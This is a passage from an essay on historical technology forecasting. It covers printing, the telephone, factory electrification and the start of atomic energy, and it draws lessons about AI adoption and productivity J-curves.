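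He was too cautious about how quickly people would adopt the technology. In a projection for 2010 that he called very conservative, half of American households had a computer and 30 percent were connected to the network. By then, roughly three-quarters actually had a computer, and about 70 percent had internet access at home.

Dewar supported his second conclusion with cases of people who had modest aims. Erasmus wanted to correct the text of the Bible, and Copernicus wanted to help reform the calendar. The builders of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, wanted to share computing power, but its users came to use it largely for email. This conclusion has held up well. Facebook began in 2004 as a website for Harvard students, and in 2018 United Nations investigators described how people had used it to spread hatred in Myanmar.

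However, Dewar then inferred that people who forecast from a technology's capabilities were unlikely to be accurate. This does not follow, because people can foresee consequences that nobody intended. No printer in Venice intended to weaken the Church, but de Strata thought that printers would do so. In an afterthought to his paper, Dewar listed abuses that a colleague had already noticed online, including viruses, junk messages, automated propaganda, and people who published an enemy's address and invited strangers to harass them. Nobody had designed the internet for these purposes, but anyone who expected more such abuses would have forecast fairly well.

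He was less successful at predicting what would happen to institutions. He wrote that copyright "will not work on networked computers". People did copy music and films illegally on an enormous scale, but copyright survived, and streaming companies now pay for licences.

Dewar based his advice against regulation on the claim that countries which suppressed printing fell behind. The Ottoman Empire and other Islamic states held back the press for centuries, and Catholic censorship drove scientific publishing towards the Protestant Netherlands. But these places differed in many other ways, and Dewar had nothing like Dittmar's comparison of similar cities. England required printers to obtain licences for most of the seventeenth century, yet Isaac Newton published his *Principia* there in 1687. More recently, China has censored the internet heavily while building some of the world's largest internet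 companies. Dewar also said little about the harm printing did. Religious pamphlets helped create the divisions behind the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which depopulated many of the German cities that had prospered from the press.

It may be too early to judge his prediction of changes as great as those that followed printing. ARPANET went online in 1969, 57 years ago. The same span after Gutenberg's first press ended in 1507, a decade before Luther published his theses.

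### Why silence is poor evidence

Fifteenth-century writers did not predict copyright or the scientific journal, but hardly any of them were trying to predict anything. Bussi was promoting books, Perotti wanted better Latin texts and de Strata wanted printing banned. As far as the surviving record shows, nobody in 1470 tried to work out how printing would have changed Europe by 1600. To show that the effects were unforeseeable, we would need serious forecasts that turned out wrong, and there are almost none for printing.

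The successful predictions are also less impressive than they look. Historians who know about the Reformation naturally notice a friar who worried about lay readers of the Bible. The worry also predated Gutenberg's press, since English bishops had restricted translations of scripture in 1409. De Strata was right that cheap Bibles would threaten orthodoxy, but he blamed the ignorant. But according to Rubin, a small group of learned priests and scholars brought the Reformation to most cities, often by preaching.

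With those reservations, the remarks can be sorted by level:

| Level | What contemporaries got right | What they got wrong or did not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Faster production and lower prices | Trithemius underrated how well printed books would survive |
| Use | Cheap learning, devotional reading, bawdy books | Mass pamphlet campaigns |
| System | Many copies would preserve a text | Readers' corrections would improve later editions |
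| Organisation | Scribes would face competition | Print shops would bring scholars, merchants and craftsmen together |
| Institution | Lay readers would challenge priests; someone might check texts before publication | Lasting Protestant churches, authors' copyright, standard national languages |

Contemporaries foresaw some of printing's effects and missed others at every level, so this case gives little support to the idea that effects simply become harder to foresee the further they are from the device. Their best remark about institutions extended a conflict they already knew, between priests and unauthorised readers. Copyright and the corrected edition required people to invent new arrangements, which fits the suggestion that effects are hard to foresee when they depend on a further invention.

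## The telephone, 1876 to 1940

We have many forecasts of the telephone's effects to check, unlike printing, for which there are almost no serious ones. In the 1970s Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues investigated who had foreseen the telephone's effects, and how. They published the chapter "Foresight and Hindsight" in 1977, and Pool's book *Forecasting the Telephone* followed in 1983.

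Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in March 1876. By 1910 Americans had seven million telephones, according to Casson's admiring *The History of the Telephone* (1910). A 1926 text in NCpedia's *Consequences of the Telephone* gives 17 million, or one for every seven people, and 70 million conversations a day.

### Checking the forecasts a century later

In the 1970s governments commissioned "technology assessments", studies that try to estimate a new technology's effects on society before it spreads. It was too early to tell whether such studies worked, so Pool carried one out on the telephone, whose effects were already known. His group read what inventors, telephone managers, journalists, reformers and social scientists wrote about the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War. They compared the forecasts with what had happened by 1976 and asked why some had been more accurate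 than others.

Elon University lists some of the forecasts in Pool's book. People expected the telephone to help democracy and grassroots organisers, move people out of cities, make working arrangements more flexible, change how armies fought, and take business from the post office. Armies did come to depend on field telephones, but the post office did not suffer much. Americans posted almost four times as many items in 1930 as in 1900.

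Some writers also thought the telephone would defeat crime, but it helped bookmakers take bets as well as helping householders call the police. Pool's group noticed that these forecasts came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts on policing. The group found very few significant forecasts by historians or social scientists, who might have been expected to think hardest about society.

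They concluded that the good forecasters had combined technical knowledge with market analysis. These forecasters knew roughly what the telephone could do, and they also asked who would pay for it and what those customers would otherwise use.

Pool acknowledged that the forecasts were hard to check. He wrote that "postdiction is almost as hard as prediction", because we often don't know what a technology caused even after the event (quoted in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight*, 2025). The group could also study only forecasts that someone had written down and kept, which favors those of founders whose telephone companies succeeded and preserved their letters.

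### Bell's network

Bell's best-known forecast is in a letter he wrote to a group of British investors in March 1878. He compared the telephone to gas and water, which reached houses through pipes branching from a main under the street. He proposed that telephone cables could also run underground, or overhead, with branch wires to homes, shops and factories, and that a central office could connect any two of them. In 1910 Casson observed that the letter seemed stale because its idea had become so familiar.

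The central office is the important part of the plan because it reduces the number of wires needed. To reach each other, 1,000 subscribers would need 499,500 wires if every pair had its own, but only 1,000 if each subscriber were connected to a central office. Bell admitted that the plan was impracticable at the time, but he expected wires to join the central offices of different cities so that people could talk across the country.

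The letter is slightly less prophetic than it looks, because a commercial exchange with 21 subscribers had opened in New Haven, Connecticut, two months earlier. Companies that ran burglar alarms, fire alarms, telegraphs and messenger services already had wires in American cities. Casson describes how some of them attached telephones and found that each customer wanted to talk to all the others. But IEEE's *Alexander Graham Bell* records that Bell had already compared the telephone to utilities on 10 March 1876, the day he first got one to carry intelligible speech, when he predicted that wires would run to houses "just like water or gas".

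Theodore Vail, who became general manager of the Bell company in 1878, took up the idea of linking cities when most people in the business expected only short lines. The first such line ran from Boston to Lowell, and Casson says it made money from the start because the owners of Lowell's mills lived in Boston. Pool's group had this sort of market analysis in mind. Vail then wanted a line from Boston to Providence. The company refused, so he raised the money from investors in Rhode Island and built it himself. The line failed at first, and people called it "Vail's Folly".

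Vail's persistence shows why it is hard to treat him and Bell simply as forecasters. Bell was writing to investors, and Vail could build what he predicted. If they were right more often than journalists, it may be partly because they understood the telephone better and partly because they made their own forecasts come true.

### Engineers and managers who got it wrong

Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the patent office, wrote to his lawyer in 1875 that the "talking telegraph" was scientifically interesting but had no commercial value at present. Gray was as good an engineer as Bell, so his case fits Pool's conclusion well. Bell's backers also fit it, since they knew business and at first told him to stop wasting time on a toy.

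American Heritage retells the story that in 1876 William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down a chance to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 and asked what use his company could make of "an electrical toy". Orton ran 7,000 telegraph offices and knew the market for messages better than almost anyone. He may never have used those words, and by the end of 1877 Western Union had set up a telephone company of its own.

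William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, supposedly said that Americans needed the telephone but the British had plenty of messenger boys. Caslon Analytics lists the line among famous bad predictions without giving a source, but Preece did tell a parliamentary committee much the same thing in 1879. He knew the technology, and he compared it with the alternative customers already had, as Pool's group recommended. He was also partly right. At the start of 1914, the United States had 9.7 telephones for every hundred people, while Denmark, the highest in Europe, had 4.5, according to The Spectator's *Some Books of the Week* (1915). Cheap messengers may explain some of Britain's delay. The Post Office also owned the telegraphs and took a tenth of the private telephone companies' income, which probably contributed too.

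An assistant postmaster general of the United States was appalled when Vail left a good government job for "a d——d old Yankee notion". He predicted sarcastically that within a year or two there would be more telephone companies than sewing machine companies. Thousands of independent telephone companies did start, but only after Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894.

Combining technical and market knowledge therefore seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Simple extrapolation could fail even when the market was well established. The 1926 text said there was "no saturation point in sight" and that the industry would grow as long as the country did. But the number of American telephones fell in the early 1930s, and a million fewer farms had one in 1940 than in 1920.

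### Concerts and news by wire

Many people in the nineteenth century expected the telephone to broadcast entertainment, as radio later did. Bell encouraged this. At the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 he had the telephone carry Hamlet's soliloquy to the judges, and the first transmission from Boston to New York was an organ playing "Yankee Doodle". The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in dressing gowns choosing among the entertainments of every city on earth.

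In Budapest the inventor Tivadar Puskás turned this into a business in 1893. His Telefon Hírmondó, or "telephone herald", read the news to subscribers over wires. The American visitor Denison (1901) reported in *The Telephone Newspaper* that the company had about 180 employees in winter and 6,200 subscribers in a city of nearly 600,000. He had expected a fad with a few score followers. Each subscriber had a pair of earpieces and a printed programme on the wall. From 10:30 a.m. to 10:30 p.m. they could hear share prices, parliamentary reports and foreign news, with concerts in the late afternoon and opera on some evenings.

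Judging by Denison's figures, the business seems to have been sound. A subscription cost 18 florins a year, compared with 150 for an ordinary telephone, so 6,200 subscribers brought in about 112,000 florins. Running costs were between 108,000 and 120,000 florins a year, which subscriptions alone roughly covered, and the company also sold advertisements at a florin for twelve seconds. Denison concluded that Americans would probably soon have the same service, with improvements.

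He was wrong about America. A company founded in 1909 acquired the American rights, and at least a dozen local firms obtained charters, but only two operated, in Newark and in Portland, Oregon, and each closed within about a year. In Budapest the service had 15,000 subscribers by 1907 and ran its own programmes until 1925, when its owners opened the city's first radio station.

Sound quality was the weak point, because engineers had no good way to amplify a signal. The company hired announcers with powerful voices, who took ten-minute turns, and Denison thought that music still could have sounded better. Vacuum-tube amplifiers, developed in the 1910s, could have fixed this. But the same tubes made radio broadcasting practical, and a radio station did not need a wire to every listener.

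It is debatable how accurate the forecast was. People who expected households to listen to concerts and news from distant places were right about what households wanted, and wrong only in expecting the telephone to provide it. Bellamy's picture is a fair description of radio in 1935, or of streaming now. But an investor who had relied on that picture to invest in telephone newspapers would have lost most of the money.

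### Skyscrapers and suburbs

Forecasts differed on whether the telephone would concentrate people in cities or scatter them. Casson wrote in 1910 that nobody had yet examined which it did more. He was certain that it had made the skyscraper possible, because people in tall office buildings could run errands by telephone. John Carty, chief engineer of AT&T, the Bell system's parent company, had made the same point in 1908. He said that if messengers had to carry every message in and out of a tall building, it would need so many lifts that too little room would be left for offices.

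Others expected people to spread out. H. G. Wells predicted in 1901 that businessmen would be able to work by telephone from houses in the country, and that great cities would thin out over whole regions.

Pool thought the telephone had contributed to both skyscrapers and suburbs. A manufacturer who could telephone his factory no longer needed an office beside it, so he could move to a tower near his bankers and customers. He could also live in the suburbs, because his family could order groceries and call a doctor by telephone. In each case the telephone let people separate two places that had needed to be close together. Where they moved depended on land prices, transport and their own preferences.

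Forecasts that the telephone would concentrate or disperse people are hard to test because both happened. Between 1880 and 1940 the urban share of the American population rose from 28 to 57 percent, and by the 1920s suburbs were growing faster than the cities they surrounded. The telephone's effect is also hard to separate from other causes. Skyscrapers needed steel frames and safe lifts, and trams and commuter railways had created suburbs before most households had a telephone. Carty's argument is stronger than most because someone could check its mechanism by counting messages and lifts.

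Carty was much less careful when he wrote about war. He ran a telephone system and was an expert on the network, but he had no expertise in the causes of war. In *World-Telephone to Level All Barriers and Bring Common Brotherhood of Man*, he predicted that telephones would reach every part of the world and that people who could talk freely would stop fighting. Commercial calls between New York and London began in 1927, and Europe was at war again twelve years later.

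### Companies that discouraged conversation

The telephone industry did not foresee that its customers would want to chat. The sociologist Claude Fischer studied decades of American telephone advertising in *Gardez le contact!* (1990), the French version of an article on how the industry discovered sociability. He found that the telephone's promoters thought of it as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would also use it for short, practical messages. The industry resisted social calls, but its customers eventually prevailed.

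According to a University of Houston account, early advertisements recommended the telephone for ordering groceries and sending urgent news. The companies complained about frivolous calls. In 1909 a manager who surveyed calls at one exchange classed 30 percent of them as "idle gossip", with an average length of seven and a half minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He wanted to reduce such calls. Advertisements did not begin to sell the telephone as a way to keep in touch with friends and relatives until the 1920s. In June 1928 Arthur Page, who ran AT&T's public relations, said in his speech *Public Relations and Sales* to the company's sales conference that it needed to change how households thought about the telephone.

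Advertisements are better evidence of how companies wanted people to use the telephone than of how they expected people to use it. Many subscribers paid a flat annual rate and shared a line with neighbours, so a long chat earned the company nothing extra and kept someone else from making a call. A manager might have understood that people liked to talk and still have wanted them to keep calls short. However, companies were also slow to encourage long conversations on long-distance calls, even though they charged for these by the minute. This suggests Fischer is right that habits of thought from telegraphy caused at least part of the delay.

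Some people had already avoided this mistake. In March 1876, Bell predicted that friends would "converse with each other without leaving home". The first telephone advertisement, in May 1877, offered a pair of instruments for "social purposes" at $20 a year, half the business price. The writer of a newspaper joke from the same years, quoted by Casson, foresaw the telephone's main domestic use better than many of the managers who later sold it. The joke was about the terrible power the invention would give to mothers-in-law, who would be able to send their voices around the globe.

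Fischer argues in *America Calling*, his history of the telephone to 1940, that consumers decide which uses of a technology prevail. LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012) also compares the telephone with the car and the internet, and suggests that the internet's builders would be similarly surprised by e-mail.

### The videophone

People began to predict the videophone almost as soon as they had the telephone. In a *Punch* cartoon of 1878, George du Maurier drew parents in London talking to their daughter in Ceylon while they watched her on a wide screen above the fireplace. AT&T exhibited its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair of 1964 and began a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. Its executives expected a million sets in use by 1980, but the service attracted only a few hundred subscribers. Video calls did not become common until the 2000s and 2010s, when they cost almost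 nothing extra on computers and phones that people already owned.

AT&T had excellent engineers and supplied most of the country's telephones, so it had both kinds of knowledge that Pool's group recommended. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* (Elton, 1991) gives several reasons why forecasters went wrong about video. They assumed that people in business meetings needed to see each other. Laboratory experiments later showed that adding pictures to a sound-only conversation helped much less than expected, but companies had already spent too much to accept the results. In 1991 audio conferences still earned far more than video ones.

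Forecasters also treated video conferencing as a replacement for business travel, so they counted the meetings that people were already travelling to. As a result, they overestimated sales and missed much of the technology's value, which came from meetings that would otherwise have happened later, without someone important, or not at all.

Trials did not reliably predict demand either. AT&T's picture telephone did well in a trial in the criminal justice system in Phoenix, Arizona, but its use did not spread. Elton thought surveys of potential users had no value for predicting demand.

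Elton's most useful criticism is of forecasting by historical analogy, in which a forecaster predicts that a new product will grow much as earlier ones did. He points out that this gives only an upper limit, because it assumes that the new product will succeed. The hardest question is whether there will be any significant demand within a reasonable time. A forecaster who looks only at the telephone, radio and television leaves out products that failed, such as the Picturephone.

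J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, was more cautious about consequences. In 1968 he correctly predicted that the transmission of pictures and text would eventually become almost as universal as the telephone. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes his next remark: "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

### The score on the five levels

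| Level | What forecasters got right | What they got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Vail expected speech to travel long distances; du Maurier and Pierce expected pictures to follow | Most telephone men expected only short lines |
| Use | Bell expected friends to talk from home | Companies expected errands and urgent messages; Denison expected telephone newspapers to spread |
| System | Bell described wires to every building, central offices and links between cities | The 1926 text expected growth without interruption |
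| Organisation | Wells expected some business to move to the home, though a century too early for most people | Exchanges first hired boys as operators, but by 1930 more than 200,000 American women did the job |
| Institution | Armies would fight differently | Telephones would defeat crime, prevent war and ruin the post office |

Bell correctly predicted the telephone network, but the industry he founded misjudged the telephone's main use at home, conversation, for about forty years. This is the opposite of what we would expect if effects were simply harder to foresee the further they were from the device. Bell had a good model for the network in gas and water mains, but his successors relied on the telegraph, which was a poor model for conversation.

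The other explanation, that forecasters miss effects that depend on a later invention, fits the failure of telephone newspapers, since Denison could hardly have anticipated radio in 1901. But it doesn't account for the industry's mistake about conversation, because gossiping by telephone required no further invention and people were already doing it while the companies told them to stop.

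## Electric power in factories, 1880 to 1930

American manufacturers began to drive machines with electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity did not rise sharply until after the First World War. Engineers had described most of the eventual gains by 1901, as the energy researcher Warren Devine found in the engineering journals of the period. People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite the delay, and they tend to assume, mostly incorrectly, that nobody at the time understood what motors could do for a factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the standard account of how factories changed.

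### A factory built around one engine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these to shorter countershafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. Other belts ran between floors through holes in the ceiling. To start a machine, the operator pulled a lever that shifted its belt from a loose pulley to one that drove the machine.

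The shafts determined much of the factory's design. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to them, regardless of the order of the work. Owners often built multistorey factories to keep the machines close to the engine, and the structure had to be strong enough to carry the shafting. Fire could spread through the belt holes, so some owners enclosed the belts in expensive towers. Every shaft turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Engineers estimated that turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

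### From one motor to hundreds

At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. A visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found the motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The owners had gained cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as before. Some firms never went further, and a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with a motor in 1962.

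The next arrangement was group drive, in which each group of related machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric was probably the first company to use it on a large scale. By 1892 its works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Workers could stop one group without stopping the rest, and the shafts could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive by belt from a single main shaft.

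Finally, with unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. The US Government Printing Office was running its presses this way by 1899. In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine describes a test there in which thirteen presses used 0.553 watt-hours per printed impression when driven by a shared shaft and 0.485 when each had its own motor. When only five presses were working, they used more than 0.83 watt-hours per impression with the shared shaft, but still 0.485 with individual motors.

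Unit drive became the usual method only after the war. Nobody ever collected figures on how factories distributed their power, so Devine inferred this date from debates in the trade press, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. There are much better figures for the motors themselves:

| Year | Steam engines' share of factory horsepower | Electric motors' share | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
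|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 81% | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 65% | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The later shares somewhat exaggerate the spread of electric power. Under unit drive, each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. Some of the increase after 1919 was therefore spare capacity.

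Output per hour rose by 47 percent in the thirty years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) uses a broader measure, total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. Total factor productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so the cause must have been something most of them shared.

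The economic historian Paul David made this case famous by comparing it with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, replied that people in 1900 might have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. The comparison slightly overstates how widespread electric power was in factories at the time. Motors supplied only a twentieth of factory horsepower in 1899, so it is not surprising that they had not yet raised the productivity of manufacturing as a whole.

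### Why a new engine saved so little

Devine estimated that driving the machinery accounted for only about a twentieth of the cost of making a product. Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year to make 100,000 units. Driving the machines costs $5,000, materials cost $40,000, and wages, the building and everything else cost $55,000. If installing motors cuts the cost of driving the machines by 20 percent, each unit becomes one cent cheaper. Now suppose the owner also rearranges the factory, and the same workers and machines produce 25 percent more.

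| | Old factory | Motor replaces engine | Factory rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving the machines | $5,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Materials | $40,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Everything else | $55,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Units made | 100,000 | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| Cost per unit | $1.00 | $0.99 | $0.88 |

Even free power would have cut the old factory's cost only to 95 cents per unit. The rearranged factory could spend three times as much on power and still make each unit for 96 cents. Samuel Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, understood this and said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

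The rearranged factory also needs a fifth less capital per unit of output, because the same building and machines produce more. New buildings could be cheaper because they no longer had to support heavy shafting. Nationally, output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years and then rose by half in the 1920s.

The extra output had several sources. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes, which saved time because lifting a heavy piece in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and workers could see better. The Government Printing Office found space for forty more presses without enlarging its building.

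The assumed gain of 25 percent is the midpoint of a range from F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, who said in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. He was summarising manufacturers' reports, and he had co-founded a company that made motors, so the true average may well have been lower. But even a 5 percent gain would have been worth more to the factory in the example than the saving in power.

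### What engineers expected

Many early calculations left out the layout of the factory. In an 1891 lecture, Louis Bell compared the cost of turning the same shafts by steam and by electricity. He regarded electricity mainly as a convenient way to move power from one place to another. Salesmen made a similar comparison when they promised to cut a factory's coal bill by 20 to 60 percent.

H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, went further in the same year. He told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that manufacturers should use electricity to distribute power inside the factory and urged them to adopt group drive. Most of his argument was still about energy, particularly the waste of turning shafts for idle machines. But he ended by noting that a printer could already equip an entire plant without line shafts or belts.

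By 1895 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers was debating whether every machine should have its own motor. C. E. Emery called this an "extreme view". He pointed out that machines in a group seldom all need full power at once, so one shared motor could be smaller and cheaper than many separate ones. Oberlin Smith said at the same meeting that it hardly mattered whether motors changed the power bill by 5, 10 or 20 percent, because the other advantages were so great. Another contributor expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of materials. By 1912 an engineering journal described the value of clear headroom for cranes as too obvious to discuss.

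These engineers forecast correctly at the level of organisation, where forecasters supposedly do worst. But they had an advantage over most forecasters because a few factories already used unit drive, so Crocker could report actual gains and predict that other factories would get them too. Devine notes that the engineers in these debates were also far ahead of ordinary practice. Spaulding complained that most manufacturers had not yet thought of using electricity to distribute power within their plants.

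Their predictions of timing were much worse. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn felt "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric still thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a factory. David calls this sort of mistake "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes people who see a technology's distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead, and gives the electrical engineers of the early twentieth century as an example.

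Some of the obstacles were missing inventions. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but engineers had no practical way to vary their speed. Most machines were still designed for belts. F. B. Duncan argued in 1904 that electric drive would make no lasting progress until toolmakers redesigned machine tools completely, and a 1928 textbook described only a trend in that direction. The history of printing suggests that people have trouble foreseeing effects that depend on a further invention. Factory electrification fits that pattern, although here the missing inventions affected the timing more than the outcome.

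Enthusiasts were less successful at predicting effects on society. Wengenroth (1993) writes in *How They Won the Market* that people at first hoped electric motors would reverse the centralisation of industry and revive small workshops. This was a sensible guess because small motors, unlike small steam engines, ran almost as efficiently as large ones. Utilities did bring power to many small manufacturers, some of whom had rented a share of a landlord's shaft. But electric power suited very large factories at least as well. Henry Ford's plant at Highland Park, where the moving assembly line began in 1913, used both group and unit drive. None of the engineers Devine quotes had predicted the assembly line.

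### Was the delay a failure of imagination?

An owner who fully understood unit drive could still have good reason not to adopt it. If the product in the example sells for a dollar, the old factory breaks even and the rearranged one earns $15,000 a year. But if the new arrangement requires a new building and machines that cost $20,000 a year in interest and wear, an owner whose old factory still works would lose $5,000 a year by replacing it. A competitor who has to build a factory anyway must pay for a building with either layout, so he should choose the new one.

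David and Wright think adoption was slow before the 1920s mostly because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new ones. Devine likewise found that utilities had more success selling electric drive to firms that were building factories than to firms that already generated their own power.

Electric power was also expensive at first. According to David, its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the following decade and 10 percent from 1912 to 1920. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 percent of it. The shift to purchased power required larger power stations, longer transmission lines, and political changes that freed utilities from regulation by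 individual towns.

Owners of new factories had no old building to protect, so their choices help separate the effects of cost and imagination. They did not adopt unit drive as soon as it worked, so the value of old plants cannot explain the whole delay. In the 1890s the more adventurous new factories chose group drive, and as late as 1926 Penney could say only that individual motors "seem to predominate" in newly installed equipment. The price of the extra motors and the lack of suitable machine tools explain some of the rest of the delay. Habit probably contributed too, since from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company found it worthwhile to lend manufacturers motors and send engineers, free of charge, to teach them how to use the motors.

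Some of the delay follows from arithmetic and would have occurred even if every owner had perfect foresight. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If each conversion saves the same amount, total savings grow fastest around the halfway point, when the most factories are converting. Earlier conversions have also reduced total costs by then, so each new saving is a larger share of them. David showed that a cost-saving technology therefore has its greatest effect on productivity growth after it passes 50 percent adoption, which electric motors did around 1919.

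Electricity may also get too much credit for the productivity surge of the 1920s. World War I and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that firms responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, and that these changes and electrification together produced the surge.

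Other countries provide a partial check. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) compares the United States with Britain, Japan and Germany. As electric power spread, growth in output per worker rose in Britain from 1.3 percent a year before 1913 to 2.5 percent in 1929–37, and in Japan from 0.9 percent before 1927 to 3.1 percent in the following eleven years. Germany had no such acceleration, perhaps because the war and its aftermath had set its industry back so far. Ristuccia and Solomou also separated the American productivity trend from the business cycle and found that it began to accelerate in about 1906, when electric motors supplied less than a quarter of factory horsepower. If they are right, the delay before electrification raised productivity growth was more than ten years shorter than it appears.

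### System solutions and the productivity J-curve

In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use this history to distinguish point solutions from system solutions. A point solution improves one task and leaves everything around it unchanged, as when a mill owner put a motor in the basement. A system solution is worthwhile only if people also change the tasks that depend on it, as when an owner redesigned the factory around unit drive. A bank that uses AI to improve its existing fraud score has a point solution. It would have a system solution if it redesigned its accounts and payments because it could now judge every transaction instantly.

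A point solution is easier to forecast because the forecaster can calculate the saving from the existing process, as Bell did. To value a system solution, someone first has to design the new process, or at least find a firm that has tried it.

Redesigning a system also costs money long before it brings any in. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory of this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units, then moves ten workers to planning a new way of working. It now makes 90 units, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the planning is a valuable investment that official statistics mostly leave out. If all 100 workers later make 120 units under the new plan, measured productivity jumps, but part of that jump is the return on the earlier planning. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs,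 roughly in the shape of a J. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* makes the same point about learning to use a new technology, which can seem to hurt productivity at first.

Factory electrification is good evidence that productivity gains can be delayed, but weak evidence for a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises. Output per hour rose in every decade from 1889 to 1919, though slowly. Output per unit of capital did fall, but it was already falling in the 1880s, before motors could have had much effect.

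*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of a dip for AI, using census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, and older firms lost the most. Firms that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster. This comparison covers only firms that survived, so it may overstate the recovery an average adopter could expect. The data also predate the spread of chatbots and AI agents.

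For European firms, by contrast, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues estimated in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (2026) that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent, with no sign of an initial loss on average. The gains were larger in firms that also spent more on training or on software and data. These findings support the idea that AI needs complementary investment, but not that productivity must fall first.

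*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Firms early in a J-curve might give these answers, but so might firms that had bought a point solution and would never gain much more from it.

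## Atomic energy, 1914 to 1963

The first people to forecast the atomic bomb had nothing to observe, whereas the engineers who forecast what electric motors would do for factories could look at a few factories that already used them. The bomb's forecasters still correctly expected that no defence would stop it, that rival states would race to build it, and that governments would try to control it by keeping track of uranium. This is strong evidence that people can foresee some effects of a radically new technology.

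### Wells's novel

By 1903 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy had shown that radioactive atoms store more than a million times as much energy as any source then known, according to *The Central Role of Energy*, a study of Soddy's thought. Soddy lectured on the discovery in Glasgow in 1908. H. G. Wells read the published lectures and dropped his other projects to write a novel, according to *Listening to the Dolphins* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

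In *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914), a professor holds up a bottle containing fourteen ounces of uranium and tells his audience that it stores as much energy as 160 tons of coal. Weight for weight, that is roughly 400,000 times the energy of coal, but nobody in the novel knows how to release it quickly until a scientist finds out how in 1933. Atomic engines go on sale in 1953 and soon throw millions of miners and steelworkers out of work, while lawyers fight over the patents. War breaks out in 1956. By the spring of 1959 atomic bombs are burning in nearly two hundred places, and the surviving rulers meet above Lake Maggiore to set up a world government.

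Wells based the war and the world government on a short argument. Science kept increasing the energy that people could direct at an enemy, but not their ability to escape it. Eventually a man could carry enough in a handbag to wreck half a city. States that could destroy each other so easily would have to give up their independence or perish. In a 1921 preface, Wells admitted that far more of the story's predictions were wrong than right, but he stood by this argument.

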